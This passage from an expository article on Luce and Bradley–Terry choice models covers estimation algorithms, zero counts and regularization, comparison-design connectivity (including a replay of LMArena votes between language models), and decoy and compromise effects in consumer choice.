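start from any positive weights, and apply the update to each alternative over and over. Hunter (2004), in *MM Algorithms for Generalized Bradley–Terry Models*, derives updates of this kind for sets of any size and explains why they work. The awkward term is −log V(M), which ties the weights in M together. A logarithm lies below each of its tangent lines, so replacing log V(M) by its tangent at the current weights gives a function that touches the log-likelihood there and never rises above it. In this simpler function each weight appears separately, and the update is the value that maximizes it. Any step up the lower function must also be a step up the log-likelihood. There is no risk of stopping at a false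 peak, because the log-likelihood is concave in the log-weights.

The steps can be very small, though. In *Efficient computation of rankings from pairwise comparisons*, Mark Newman groups the terms of the same condition differently. Yeung, Kaiser and Radicchi extend the idea beyond pairs in *Efficient inference of rankings from multi-body comparisons* (2025). Write n(a, M) for the number of times the person took a from M. For single choices, and without any statistical prior, their update becomes

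new v(a) = Σ n(a, M) [V(M) − v(a)]/V(M) ÷ Σ [n(M) − n(a, M)]/V(M).

The numerator covers the occasions on which the person took a, and the denominator those on which they passed it over. Starting from equal weights and updating apples, bread, cheese and dates in turn, the two methods give these odds of apples to dates:

| Round | Zermelo's update | Newman's update |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.93 | 2.48 |
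| 2 | 2.38 | 2.70 |
| 3 | 2.57 | 2.74 |
| 4 | 2.65 | 2.73 |

With four foods, the difference would be too small to notice. On artificial data with 1,000 players and 50,000 games, Newman's method needed 12 rounds on average, while Zermelo's needed 1,270. The gain on real data ranged from a factor of 3.4, for plays in American football, to 41, for judgements of which of two people in photographs looked older. Newman also proves that, for pairs, each update raises the likelihood unless it is already at its maximum.

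Another option is Newton's method, which uses the curvature of the log-likelihood to take larger steps. It often needs only a handful of them, but each requires solving a system of equations with as many unknowns as there are free weights, and a step can overshoot and lower the likelihood. Hunter had to add a safeguard to make it work on the results of 36 NASCAR races. Even then it took about 65 times as much arithmetic as the simple update. (A race is a ranking, but the model treats it as a series of choices: the winner from all the cars, the runner-up from the rest, and so on.)

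Breaking larger sets into pairs makes it possible to use software for pairs, but it treats a single decision as several independent ones. For example, a choice of apples from {apples, bread, cheese} would count as one win over bread and one over cheese. This method still finds the right weights given unlimited data, but with limited data its estimates are less precise and its standard errors are too small. In most of the datasets that Yeung and colleagues examined, including football tournaments and two sushi surveys, a model fitted to the whole sets generally predicted unseen outcomes better than one fitted to pairs. Elections to the American Psychological Association were an exception, where using pairs did not make predictions worse.

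### A random walk that settles on the prior

A different family of methods builds a random walk over the alternatives. The walker stands on one food at a time and tends to move to foods that the person chose over it. Over a long walk, the share of time spent on each food settles down to what mathematicians call the *stationary distribution*. If the moves have the right probabilities, this distribution is the preference prior. (Such a walk is a Markov chain, which has nothing to do with the chains of alternatives above.)

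Negahban, Oh and Shah (2012), in *Rank Centrality*, give a version for pairs. A walker on a moves to b with probability proportional to the fraction of their comparisons that b won, and otherwise stays put. The constant of proportionality is the same for every pair, and small enough that the probabilities of leaving any alternative never exceed 1 in total. With unlimited data, the fraction that b wins is v(b)/(v(a) + v(b)). Suppose that the walker is on each alternative with probability proportional to its weight. The flow from a to b is then proportional to

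v(a) × v(b)/(v(a) + v(b)),

and so is the flow from b to a. Traffic in the two directions balances, so the probabilities stay as they are, just as they do for a person who keeps comparing the item in mind with another. If the comparison graph is connected, no other distribution has this property.

With finite data, the traffic between two alternatives need not balance, but total traffic into each alternative still equals total traffic out. An alternative gains from beating strong alternatives, so the estimate uses every chain of comparisons at once. In simulations with 400 alternatives, Negahban and colleagues found that this method's errors were about as small as those of maximum likelihood. Scoring each alternative by the share of comparisons it won left an error that remained however much data they used. The same fault put cheese ahead of bread in the lunch table.

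*Rank Centrality* assumes that people have compared every pair equally often. When they haven't, three comparisons of one pair carry as much weight as 300 of another. *Fast and Accurate Inference of Plackett–Luce Models*, by Maystre and Grossglauser, uses counts instead of fractions and allows sets of any size. In its *Luce spectral ranking*, each choice from a set of k alternatives adds 1/k to the rate at which the walker moves from each rejected alternative to the chosen one. For the lunch data, the 40 choices of apples from the three-member set add 13.3 to each of the rates from bread and cheese to apples. The complete walk gives weights of 2.70, 2.17, 1.63 and 1, close to the maximum-likelihood values. With the original counts, which fit a prior exactly, it returns 4, 3, 2 and 1.

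If each choice adds 1/V(M) instead of 1/k, the balance between traffic in and traffic out becomes exactly the condition for maximum likelihood. V(M) depends on the unknown weights, so the iterative version of the method starts with 1/k, finds the stationary distribution, uses it to compute V(M), and repeats. One more pass changes the odds of apples to dates from 2.70 to 2.73. Each pass solves the balance for all alternatives together, whereas Newman's update solves it for one at a time.

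Solving for all of them matters when the dataset is large and sparsely connected. On one of Maystre and Grossglauser's datasets, with more than a million comparisons of about 16,000 YouTube videos, Zermelo's update took 8,680 rounds and more than six hours to converge, while the iterative random walk took 12 rounds and about seven minutes. On 5,000 people's rankings of sushi, where nearly every item had been compared with nearly every other, both took about a second or less. Zermelo's update passes information only between alternatives that have been feasible together, and *Accelerated MM Algorithms for Ranking Scores Inference from Comparison Data* (2019) relates its speed to how well those joint appearances connect the items.

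A single pass gives only an approximation, which is sometimes rough. Maystre and Grossglauser compared its log-weights with those from maximum likelihood. The typical difference was 0.03 for the sushi data, but 1.29 for a collection of 5,503 animated images with about 35 comparisons each. A difference of 1.29 is a factor of 3.6 in the weights. The derivation also relies on the choice axiom throughout, and they note that Thurstone's normal model has no such random walk.

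The same likelihood appears in medicine. The standard model of survival times treats each death as a choice of one patient from those still at risk, with probability proportional to that patient's hazard. *Spectral Survival Analysis* (Shi and Ioannidis, 2025) adapts the random walk to this problem, mainly to save memory when a neural network computes the hazards from images.

### When a count is zero

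All of these methods can fail if someone never chose certain alternatives over certain others. Suppose that a smaller study records the following choices:

| Feasible set | Choices |
|---|---|
| {apples, bread} | 4 apples, 3 bread |
| {cheese, dates} | 6 cheese, 3 dates |
| {apples, cheese} | 5 apples, 0 cheese |

These data have no maximum-likelihood estimate, even though the person took every food at least three times and chains connect all four. Let s be the odds of choosing apples over cheese. The probability of choosing apples five times in a row is [s/(1 + s)]⁵, which is 0.03 for s = 1, 0.59 for s = 9 and 0.95 for s = 99. Doubling the weights of both apples and bread always raises the likelihood, because it makes the third row more probable and leaves the first two unchanged. An algorithm run on these data keeps moving the weights of cheese and dates towards zero until it is stopped.

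L. R. Ford found the general rule in 1957. The likelihood has exactly one maximum with finite log-weights if, for every split of the alternatives into two groups, someone chose a member of the first group when a member of the second was feasible, and someone did the reverse. Otherwise it has none. In the table, the split between {apples, bread} and {cheese, dates} fails this condition.

An equivalent check is to draw an arrow from a to b if the person ever chose a when b was feasible, and see whether the arrows lead from every alternative to every other. A single zero doesn't prevent a finite estimate if the arrows still lead from one alternative to the other through others. If the person had also chosen dates over bread once, the arrows would lead from cheese to dates to bread to apples, and the estimate would be finite even though the person never chose cheese over apples.

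A zero like this is usually weak evidence about the true odds. Someone with odds of 9 for apples over cheese will choose apples five times in a row 59% of the time. Even after 20 choices, there is a 12% chance that they have never chosen cheese.

Ordinary data can fail Ford's condition. Of the 87 drivers in the NASCAR season that Hunter analyzed, four finished last in every race they entered, so he had to leave them out. The estimates for the remaining 83 were finite but not all sensible. P. Jones, who finished fourth in his only race, got a weight about eight times that of Mark Martin, who averaged twelfth place over all 36 races.

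Hunter warns that the estimate has no true standard deviation for a standard error to approximate, because before anyone collects the data there is always some chance that they will fail the condition and make a log-weight infinite. The formula 1/n_a + 1/n_b describes the shape of the likelihood near its peak, so it is reliable only if the likelihood has a well-behaved peak.

### Keeping the weights finite

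The simplest remedy is to add a *pseudo-count*, a small number ε of imaginary choices, to every count in a pair. Negahban and colleagues do this before building their random walk and suggest ε = 1 when nothing better is known. For the five choices of apples over cheese, the odds are 6 with ε = 1, 11 with ε = 1/2, and 51 with ε = 1/10.

Pseudo-counts are a form of *statistical prior*, the analyst's distribution over the unknown weights rather than the chooser's distribution over foods. A common one is the Dirichlet distribution, whose density for a preference prior p is proportional to the product of p(a)^(α−1) over all alternatives. Multiplying the likelihood by this density is equivalent to adding α − 1 imaginary choices of each alternative from the full set X, so α = 2 adds one choice of each food. Giving each unnormalized weight v(a) an independent gamma distribution with shape α leads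 to the same most probable preference prior. Zermelo's update then needs only α − 1 added to the numerator and a constant added to the denominator.

Newman prefers to add imaginary choices involving a hypothetical average opponent with weight 1, giving each player one win and one loss against it. This corresponds to assuming, before seeing any games, that each player's chance of beating the average opponent is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Since every player has both beaten this opponent and lost to it, Ford's condition always holds. The R package in *Modelling rankings in R* (2018) also adds comparisons with a hypothetical item, which keeps both the estimates and their standard errors finite.

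A *penalty* works directly on the log-weights. The ridge penalty subtracts (λ/2) Σ u(a)² from the log-likelihood, so the estimate includes large positive or negative log-weights only if they improve the fit enough to offset the penalty. It is equivalent to a normal statistical prior with variance 1/λ for each log-weight.

The estimates from these remedies differ most when the data contain little information. The table gives the estimated odds of apples to cheese when these are the only two foods and the counts are 5–0, 50–0 or 40–10.

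| Remedy | 5–0 | 50–0 | 40–10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | infinite | infinite | 4.00 |
| Add 1/2 to each count | 11 | 101 | 3.86 |
| Dirichlet or gamma, α = 2 | 6 | 51 | 3.73 |
| One win and one loss against an average item | 9 | 63 | 3.84 |
| Ridge penalty, λ = 1 | 5.1 | 29 | 3.69 |
| Ridge penalty, λ = 0.1 | 29 | 190 | 3.97 |

The choice of remedy determines the estimate in the first column but hardly matters in the last. Five choices out of five rule out odds below about 1.2 at the usual 5% level but set no upper limit, so both 5.1 and 29 are consistent with the data. An analyst who reports one of these estimates should also report the remedy used, and preferably how the estimate changes under a different one.

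Of these methods, the ridge penalty restrains the estimates most when there are long runs of zeros, because it grows with the square of the log-weight, while the penalty from the imaginary choices grows only in proportion to the log-weight. If some alternatives are hundreds of times more popular than others, ridge estimates with λ = 1 will understate the difference until many choices have been observed.

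For the main lunch data, with 280 choices and no zeros, the Dirichlet remedy with α = 2 moves the odds of apples to dates only from 2.73 to 2.68. It can still be slow to compute. On the American football data, Newman's method took 15 rounds without a statistical prior and about 6,000 with one. With the prior, only the imaginary games determine the overall scale of the weights, and they constrain it only weakly. Yeung and colleagues found that rescaling the weights after every round speeds up the computation.

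A statistical prior can also allow exact ties. Morel-Balbi and Kirkley (2025), in *Learning when to rank*, give alternatives the same weight unless the data contain enough evidence to separate them. Their method, applied to hiring between American computer science departments, finds a small elite group whose members it cannot meaningfully rank.

Remedies that add imaginary choices or penalize the weights also produce an answer when the comparison graph has several components, but the remedy alone then determines how the weight is divided between components. If the shop only ever offers {apples, bread} and {cheese, dates}, a Dirichlet prior with α = 2 gives each pair exactly half of the total weight, however many choices are observed. The software's output doesn't show that this has happened, so the analyst has to check the comparison graph before applying the remedy.

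## How many choices are needed, and where to spend them

A researcher who can collect only a fixed number of choices has to divide them among feasible sets. For a single pair of alternatives, the log-odds estimated from m choices have a variance of about 1/[m q(1 − q)], where q is the true probability of choosing the first alternative over the second. At even odds the variance is about 4/m, so 100 choices give a standard error of about 0.2 and 400 choices give about 0.1.

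Reaching a standard error of 0.2 takes more choices when the odds are lopsided, about 280 if the true odds are 9 to 1 and about 2,500 if they are 99 to 1. Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015) prove in *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* that the worst-case error of even the best estimator grows without limit if the weights may be arbitrarily far apart.

An alternative of intermediate weight can help here. Suppose the odds of a to b are 99, and c lies halfway between them on the log scale, so that the odds of a to c and of c to b are both about 10. Offering {a, b} m times estimates the log odds of a to b with a variance of about 101/m. Splitting the m choices equally between {a, c} and {c, b} reduces the variance to about 48/m. Using such a halfway alternative gives a lower variance than offering {a, b} directly when the odds of a to b exceed about 28.

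### A line of alternatives and a well-mixed design

Suppose two researchers each collect 900 choices between pairs drawn from ten equally popular alternatives. One arranges the alternatives in a line and offers each neighbouring pair 100 times. The other offers each of the 45 possible pairs 20 times.

In the electrical picture from the discussion of chains, the *effective resistance* between two alternatives is the resistance of the whole network between them, and it approximates the variance of their log-odds. The ends of the line are connected by nine wires of 0.04 each in series, so their effective resistance is 0.36 and the standard error is 0.6. In the second design, every pair has an effective resistance of 0.04 and a standard error of 0.2. A pair's own 20 choices alone would give a standard error of 0.45, so four-fifths of the precision comes from chains through other alternatives.

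*Algebraic connectivity*, written λ, describes the whole design with one number. Let x(a) be the error in the estimated log-weight of a, with the errors adding up to zero. Choices from {a, b} can expose these errors only through the difference x(a) − x(b). If m(a, b) is the number of choices from {a, b}, λ is the smallest value of

Σ m(a, b) [x(a) − x(b)]² / Σ x(a)²

over all such patterns of error except no error at all. The first sum runs over pairs and the second over alternatives. A small λ means that some pattern of error would go almost unnoticed. On the line, that pattern is a gradual drift from one end to the other, which makes little difference between neighbours. If the graph is disconnected, λ is 0.

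| Design for ten alternatives, 900 choices | Choices per pair | λ | Standard error, pairs offered | Standard error, worst pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line | 100 | 9.8 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| Ring | 90 | 34 | 0.20 | 0.33 |
| Star | 100 | 100 | 0.20 | 0.28 |
| Every pair | 20 | 200 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

All four designs are equally precise about the pairs they include, and differ only in how precisely they estimate the odds between alternatives that were never offered together. Shah and colleagues prove more generally that, with n alternatives and N comparisons, the average squared error over the comparisons actually made is of order n/N for any connected graph. *Deep Ranking with Heterogeneous Effects* (Luo, Fang and colleagues, 2026) has the corresponding term √(n/N), plus a second term for learning how the weights vary with circumstances such as a tennis player's age.

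The shape matters more as the number of alternatives grows. For the star and the design with every pair, Shah and colleagues find that the total squared error in the log-weights is of order n²/N for n alternatives and N choices, which is the best possible. The average error therefore stays the same as long as the number of choices per alternative does not change. For the line and the ring, the total error is at least of order n³/N, so doubling the alternatives requires at least eight times as many choices to keep the total error the same, compared with four times for the star and the design with every pair.

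A good design doesn't have to include every pair. With 1,000 alternatives there are 499,500 pairs, but giving each alternative ten partners takes only 5,000, and picking the partners at random usually produces a well-connected graph. A star design, which pairs every other alternative with a single reference item, also does well in theory, but only if the reference item is a sensible choice. If it is far more popular than the rest, every comparison has lopsided odds, so each choice provides little information.

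Real data can look more like the line. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) examines professional tennis, where players cluster by era. Its connectivity measure adjusts for how often each player appears and would be about 1 if every pair were compared equally often. The tennis data score 0.05, despite containing 125,137 matches among 1,103 players. A simulated random graph of 1,000 alternatives scores 0.67 with only 16,481 comparisons.

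### Guarantees for uneven designs

In September 2026, Fang and colleagues still listed a general theory for uneven comparison graphs as an open problem. Much of the earlier work either assumed that researchers pick pairs uniformly at random or gave weaker results when some alternatives appeared far more often than others. Two papers from October 2026 largely remove these limitations for pairs.

The simpler result is due to Yang and Ma (2026), in *Graph-monotone entrywise guarantees for MLE and Rank Centrality on general comparison graphs*. Let K be the largest weight divided by the smallest, and measure log-weights from their average. If λ is at least C K² log n, then with probability at least 1 − C/n¹⁰ no estimated log-weight is off by more than

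C′ K (log n)^(3/2) / √λ.

C and C′ are constants that don't depend on the design or the weights. The bound holds for maximum likelihood, and for the random walk of *Rank Centrality* if each pair counts in proportion to its number of comparisons. Extra comparisons never lower λ, so they never worsen the bound. The theorem doesn't give values for C and C′, so it is more useful for comparing designs than for calculating a sample size.

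The proof starts at the median error and moves upwards in steps of a constant times K√(log n/λ). Each step passes at least three-quarters of the alternatives whose errors were still larger, so none remain after about log n steps. The same argument applies to errors below the median. Multiplying the step size by the number of steps gives the bound.

Han and colleagues bound the error for each pair separately. Let R be the effective resistance between a and b, and let λ* be the connectivity after multiplying each pair's number of choices by its own q(1 − q). If K stays bounded and λ* is much larger than (log n)², then for large n the error in the log-odds of a to b is at most a constant times

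√(K R log n) + K (log n)² / λ*,

for all pairs at once, with probability at least 1 − 1/n². The first term is random noise specific to the pair. The second depends on the whole graph and covers a bias that arises because the likelihood is not exactly quadratic.

The bias can matter even in a huge dataset. Suppose two alternatives with weights 2 and 1/2 are never offered together, but people compare each of them 50 times with each of 1,000 others, all of weight 1. The formula in Han and colleagues' paper implies that the log-odds between the two, estimated from these 100,000 choices, has a standard error of 0.013 and an upward bias of 0.015. A confidence interval that ignored the bias would be off-centre by more than a standard error. Adding more of the other alternatives reduces only the standard error, whereas collecting more choices per pair also reduces the bias.

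For larger feasible sets, Shah and colleagues show that the best possible total error is still of order n²/N if the size of the sets is bounded. Spreading the choices evenly over all sets of the same size achieves this order, and the size changes only the constant. In *A unified analysis of likelihood-based estimators in the Plackett–Luce model* (2023), Han and Xu allow sets of different sizes and uneven designs. They prove that the largest error of the maximum-likelihood weights shrinks to zero under conditions on connectivity, and that the errors become approximately normal if the design is also reasonably balanced. *Spectral Ranking Inferences based on General Multiway Comparisons* (2023) covers random-walk estimates for similar data. Fang and colleagues report that, under suitable conditions, the two-step version of these estimates is as precise as maximum likelihood in large samples.

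### What the data reveal last

In a well-mixed graph, the precision of the estimated log-odds between two alternatives depends mainly on how often each one appears. If a and b are equally popular and appear in d(a) and d(b) comparisons, the variance is roughly 4/d(a) + 4/d(b), a version of a result that Han and colleagues prove for designs without repeated pairs. If a appears 500 times and b 20 times, the standard error is 0.46. Another 500 comparisons of a with other alternatives would only reduce it to 0.45.

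An alternative can also be on offer all the time and hardly ever chosen. Suppose two alternatives have prior weights of 0.01 and 0.02. In 1,000 choices from the full set X, the person takes them about 10 and 20 times, which gives their log-odds a standard error of 0.39. Offering just these two would reach the same precision with about 30 choices, because no choices would go to the favourites. (The *share* of a rare alternative is easy to estimate in absolute terms. After those 1,000 choices, the standard error of the 0.01 is only 0.003. Someone who wants to predict choices from the full set can live with that, but it is a poor guide to what happens when the favourites run out.)

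The relative scale of two weakly linked groups also takes many choices to learn. If we divide the ten alternatives into two groups of five, compare every pair within each group, and compare only one pair across the groups, we use 21 pairs. Spreading the 900 choices evenly over them gives a λ of only 12.8, barely better than the line. An error in the one link between the groups shifts five log-weights together, and we can't detect it from comparisons within a group.

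### A replay of votes between language models

Yang and Ma tested the effect of such groups on real votes from LMArena, a website where people compare answers from two language models to the same prompt. They took the 30 models with the most comparisons and dropped ties and votes rating both answers as bad. In each of 200 trials, they set aside 20% of the votes on each pair of models to fit reference weights and drew two datasets from the rest.

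Both datasets started from the same random graph with ten comparisons per model, 150 in all, and grew by 150 comparisons at each of ten steps. For *local repetition*, Yang and Ma randomly divided the 30 models into ten groups of three once per trial, then added five comparisons between each pair within a group at each step. For *global linking*, they randomly paired off all 30 models ten times at each step. Both designs ended with 1,650 comparisons, 110 per model, but the median connectivity was 7.97 for local repetition and 95.0 for global linking.

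Error was the largest difference between the estimated and reference log-weights across the 30 models. It was lower with global linking for both maximum likelihood and Rank Centrality, and the two estimators performed similarly. Yang and Ma plot the median errors as curves but don't give the values.

A rough calculation for equally strong models suggests the size of the effect. With global linking, a log-weight that depends on 110 well-mixed comparisons has a variance of about 4/110, or a standard error of about 0.19. With local repetition, a group of three has at most 30 comparisons with outsiders, all from the starting graph, so the level of the whole group has a standard error of about 0.37. The 1,500 added comparisons barely reduced this error, because they only improved the estimated odds between models in the same group.

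A single set of weights may not fit the real votes, and then the estimates depend on which pairs supply the data. The reference weights came from votes on every pair, which may be part of why they resemble the globally linked estimates. Yang and Ma's simulations avoid this problem. They compared three designs for 64 alternatives: every pair, only pairs from different groups of 16, and only pairs from different groups of 32. With the same number of choices per pair, the maximum likelihood errors differed between designs, but plotted against λ they fell on a single curve proportional to 1/√λ.

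### Choosing the next feasible set

The simplest rule is to link alternatives that are far apart in the graph. If the researcher with the line of ten alternatives can collect another 100 choices, spreading them over the nine existing links reduces the standard error of the difference between the two ends from 0.60 to 0.57. Offering the two ends together 100 times instead reduces it to 0.19 and raises λ from 9.8 to 38.

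The distance between two options has to be weighed against how lopsided their odds are. If the log-odds of a to b have variance R, and q is the probability of choosing a from {a, b}, one more choice from that pair reduces the variance to about R/[1 + q(1 − q)R]. The proportional gain is therefore largest for the pair with the highest score, q(1 − q)R. In the lunch data with 70 choices of apples and 30 of dates from {apples, dates}, bread and dates have the least certain odds, with a standard error of 0.27. Bread and dates score 0.016, as do bread and cheese, while apples and dates score only 0.007. Bread was feasible on 90 occasions, about half as many as each of the other foods, so almost any pair that includes bread is a good one to offer. A hundred choices from {bread, dates} would reduce that pair's standard error to 0.17.

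This rule uses earlier choices to pick the next set. Yang and Ma prove that their error bound still holds in this case if the initial comparisons alone made λ large enough. The bound uses the λ calculated from the final design, and it holds even if an adversary who knows the true weights picks the extra pairs. It limits the error of the estimates but doesn't show that the usual standard errors remain accurate.

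A larger set gives more information per choice when the researcher wants the odds for every pair and the alternatives are about equally popular. If people choose 900 times from all ten alternatives, each alternative is chosen about 90 times, and the standard error for every pair is √(1/90 + 1/90), or 0.15, compared with 0.20 when the 900 choices come from pairs. When choices are spread evenly over sets of k equally popular alternatives, each choice gives as much information as 2 − 2/k choices from pairs. That is 1.33 for sets of three, 1.6 for five and 1.8 for ten, and it stays below 2 for sets of any size.

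A pair is better than a larger set when only one comparison matters. Offering the same two alternatives 900 times gives a standard error of 0.07 for their log-odds. A pair is also better when a larger set would include a strong favourite. If one alternative takes 90% of the choices and two others take 5% each, 100 choices give a standard error of 0.63 for the log-odds between those two. With the favourite removed, 100 choices would give 0.20.

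The advantage of larger sets also depends on people choosing from them as carefully as from pairs. Shah and colleagues expect choices to become noisier as sets grow, and cite a recommendation to offer no more than seven options. Going from five options to ten raises the value of a choice only from 1.6 to 1.8, so a little extra noise or a few more seconds per choice would cancel the gain.

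## Why odds differ from one feasible set to another

The estimates so far have assumed that the odds of choosing a over b are the same whatever else is on offer. If the odds differ between feasible sets by more than chance can explain, the other options may be affecting the chooser's own odds. The difference may also come from how the data were collected. A dataset that pools different people, or lists options nobody noticed, can show changing odds even if everyone in it has a preference prior that better data could reveal.

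*Regularity*, a weaker condition than constant odds, helps to tell the causes apart. It means that adding an alternative to a feasible set never raises the probability of choosing one that was already there. Every preference prior implies regularity, because a new alternative adds to the total weight and so lowers the share of each existing one. Constant odds also requires those shares to fall by the same proportion.

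### Similar alternatives

Gérard Debreu raised the best-known objection to constant odds in 1960, in a review of Luce's book. His example involves a recording of a Debussy quartet and two recordings of Beethoven's eighth symphony under different conductors. Suppose a listener chooses the Debussy over either Beethoven three times in five and doesn't care who conducts. The weights are then 3, 2 and 2, so the Luce model gives the Debussy a probability of only 3/7 when all three are available. The model therefore predicts that adding a second Beethoven recording would lead a listener who usually chooses Debussy to choose Beethoven more often than not.

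Economists usually illustrate this with buses. A commuter takes the car and a red bus equally often, so the odds of car to red bus are 1. The bus company then adds a blue bus that is otherwise identical. A commuter who doesn't care about colour will still drive half the time and split the other half between the buses. The probabilities are then 1/2 for the car and 1/4 for each bus, and the odds of car to red bus rise to 2. Under constant odds, each option would instead have probability 1/3, so adding a bus that differs only in colour would reduce driving from 1/2 to 1/3 of trips.

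If each option's value is its utility plus random noise, the two buses share their noise. On a morning when the commuter feels like taking the bus, both buses become more attractive, so the car is in effect competing with a single option. The Gumbel version of the Luce model assumes independent noise for every option, which gives the blue bus a separate chance of being preferred to the car.

The problem can't be detected from pairs alone, because the error appears only when all three options are feasible. The odds are 1 in each of {car, red bus}, {car, blue bus} and {red bus, blue bus}, so the cycle equation holds and chaining the odds gives each option a prior of 1/3.

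A defender of the axiom can treat the two buses as one alternative, which restores constant odds. This is harder to do when a new alternative is only partly similar to an existing one. Suppose a tram attracts 30% of commuters, four-fifths of them from the bus. The car's share falls from 50% to 44% and the bus's from 50% to 26%, so the odds of car to bus rise from 1 to 1.7. Merging the bus and tram would ignore a difference that some commuters care about, but keeping them separate violates the axiom.

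Marketing researchers call this pattern the *similarity hypothesis*, which says that a new product takes more than its proportional share from the products most like it. *Adding Asymmetrically Dominated Alternatives* (Huber, Payne and Puto, 1982) cites evidence for it in both individual and aggregate choices. *Probabilities of Choices Among Very Similar Objects* (Becker and DeGroot, 1974) describes a 1963 experiment that Becker, DeGroot and Jacob Marschak designed around Debreu's objection. According to Huber and colleagues, people's choices among gambles in that experiment satisfied regularity but not proportionality. The bus example fits the same description, since adding the blue bus raises no other vehicle's share. But if the commuter's own odds really move from 1 to 2, the commuter has no preference prior over the three vehicles.

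### Decoys

In 1977 Luce still regarded regularity as the only general property of choice probabilities that experiments had not refuted. Huber and colleagues refuted it five years later with a *decoy*, an option that is clearly worse than one of the others but not clearly worse than the rest. One of their questions offered a six-pack of beer for $1.80 with a quality rating of 50 and another for $2.60 with a rating of 70. A decoy at $2.20 with a rating of 40 is more expensive and worse than the first beer, the *target*, but cheaper than the second, the *competitor*. Decoys attracted only about 2% of choices, yet they tended to shift choices towards the target, a result known as the *attraction effect*.

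Huber and colleagues suggest several possible mechanisms, including a series of comparisons. Suppose a person compares two options picked at random, drops the loser, and compares the winner with the third. The target always beats the decoy, and every other comparison is a coin toss. Without the decoy, the target and competitor each win half the time. With it, the target wins 7 times in 12, the competitor 4 times, and the decoy once. The odds of target to competitor rise from 1 to 1.75 because the decoy sometimes eliminates the competitor but never the target. The target's share rises from 50% to 58%, so regularity fails too.

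The experiment involved 153 business students and six kinds of product, each described by two attributes. Without a decoy, 44% picked the first of two cars. With a decoy that the first car dominated, 66% did, raising the odds from 0.79 to about 1.9. The target's share was higher with the decoy in 18 of 24 cases, and the average gain was 9 percentage points. Huber and colleagues had also expected a decoy to make the target's weakness look smaller by stretching the range of values on that attribute. But stretching the range further made no difference, since moderate and extreme decoys both added about 13 points.

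Simonson (1989), in *Choice Based on Reasons*, argues that people who are unsure what they prefer take the option they can best justify. How much quality is worth an extra dollar is a matter of taste, but nobody can dispute that the target beats the decoy. He gave 372 students choices with no decoy or with a decoy that one of the two original options dominated. His percentages imply these odds:

| Odds | No decoy | Decoy favours the first | Decoy favours the second |
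|---|---|---|---|
| Beer at $1.90 to better beer at $2.80 | 0.45 | 0.78 | 0.25 |
| Car with a smoother ride to car with better mileage | 0.64 | 1.88 | 0.30 |

For the cars, swapping one decoy for another changed the odds by a factor of six. Simonson also told some of the students that the class would evaluate their choices. In this group, the gap between an option's share when it dominated the decoy and its share when its rival did was about 17 points wider than among the other students, as his explanation predicts.

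### Compromises

Adding an option can also raise the share of a similar option, even if the new one is not worse. If a shop sells a cheap television and a better, more expensive one, some people will switch to the more expensive one when the shop adds a luxury model, because it is now the middle choice. Simonson predicted this *compromise effect* and tested it with five products. Options had market shares 17.5 points higher on average when they were in the middle, and the increase was statistically significant in 9 of 11 cases. Similarity has the opposite effect, because a new option that is as good as a similar existing one takes customers from it. Adding the luxury model could therefore raise or lower the middle television's share, depending on which effect is stronger.

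His test with calculator batteries removes the similarity effect. Students could choose only between a battery that lasts 12 hours, with a 2% risk of corrosion, and one that lasts 14 hours, with a 4% risk. The question also described a third battery that was unavailable. When the third battery lasted 10 hours and had no risk, 66% chose the 12-hour one. When it lasted 16 hours and had a 6% risk, only 40% did. The odds of choosing the 12-hour battery over the 14-hour one were 1.9 in the first case and 0.67 in the second, although the feasible set was the same. No rule that depends only on the feasible set can produce both figures. A researcher who records feasible sets perfectly could still miss the cause, which was the description of the unavailable battery.

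### How far the effects extend

These experiments described each option with a pair of numbers, whereas shoppers usually see, touch or taste at least some of what they are buying. Frederick, Lee and Baskin (2014), in *The Limits of Attraction*, ran 38 studies to test whether this matters. In 19 of them, people chose among things such as drinks they had tasted, pieces of fruit, or apartments with photographs of the view. Participants were randomly assigned to see a decoy or not. None of the 19 studies found a significant attraction effect.

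Other studies kept the options fixed and varied only the presentation. Two offered gambles, with the chance of winning given either as a percentage or as the shaded part of a wheel. A third offered televisions, with picture quality shown either as a rating or as a photograph. The odds of target to competitor, calculated from the published counts, were:

| Options | Presentation | Without decoy | With decoy | Odds ratio |
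|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gambles, first study | Percentages | 0.16 | 0.39 | 2.4 |
| Gambles, first study | Wheels | 0.31 | 0.35 | 1.1 |
| Gambles, second study | Percentages | 0.27 | 0.58 | 2.2 |
| Gambles, second study | Wheels | 0.52 | 0.54 | 1.0 |
| Televisions | Ratings | 0.50 | 1.36 | 2.7 |
| Televisions | Photographs | 1.14 | 0.55 | 0.5 |

The decoy more than doubled the odds when the options were described only in numbers. It barely changed them when the options were shown with wheels and halved them when they were shown with photographs, although a much larger web survey did not reproduce that reversal.

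Yang and Lynn (2014), in *More Evidence Challenging the Robustness and Usefulness of the Attraction Effect*, similarly produced a reliable attraction effect in 11 of 91 attempts across 23 product classes.

The original researchers replied that the replications had their own limitations, as Lang (2026) recounts in *Context effects in consumer decision-making*. According to Lee (2014), Simonson maintained that the effect still applies, with caveats. One condition is that people must notice that the decoy is inferior. Some people in Frederick and colleagues' hotel study may not have noticed, since 13% chose the decoy, a less attractive room at the same price as the target. But this can't explain the results with wheels. In the second gamble study, the odds barely changed even though only one person in 204 took the decoy, which suggests that almost everyone saw it was inferior.

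Frederick and colleagues tested whether a decoy raises the target's share, but a fall in the odds is just as damaging to a preference prior as a rise. When they added an unappealing third bottle, labelled "Duck Fart Spring Water", to a choice between two brands of water, the target's share fell from 70% to 52% and its odds against the competitor fell from 2.3 to 1.1. This was the only significant *repulsion effect*, as they call it, that they found.

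An option's odds against another can also change when its own share barely does. In the hotel study, the target's share fell slightly, from 70% to 67%, but its odds against the competitor rose from 2.3 to 3.4, because the decoy took its customers mainly from the competitor. With only 129 participants, that rise could easily be chance. In *Where are the context effects?*, a meta-analysis of 23 papers with 29,538 observations, Cai and Pleskac find that similarity, attraction and compromise all robustly change an option's share relative to another, but that attraction and compromise only weakly affect absolute shares. Constant odds is an assumption about relative shares, so the meta-analysis is evidence against it even where regularity holds.

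The effect may not require numerals. Trueblood and colleagues (2013), in *Not Just for Consumers*, found all three effects in one perceptual task, though Frederick and colleagues could not replicate their attraction result. *Preferential attraction effects with visual stimuli* (2023) reports attraction when the visual attributes differ in quantity and repulsion when they differ in kind. This would explain why a diluted drink fails to help a full-strength one of the same flavour, since the diluted drink provides no scale for comparing grape with cherry.

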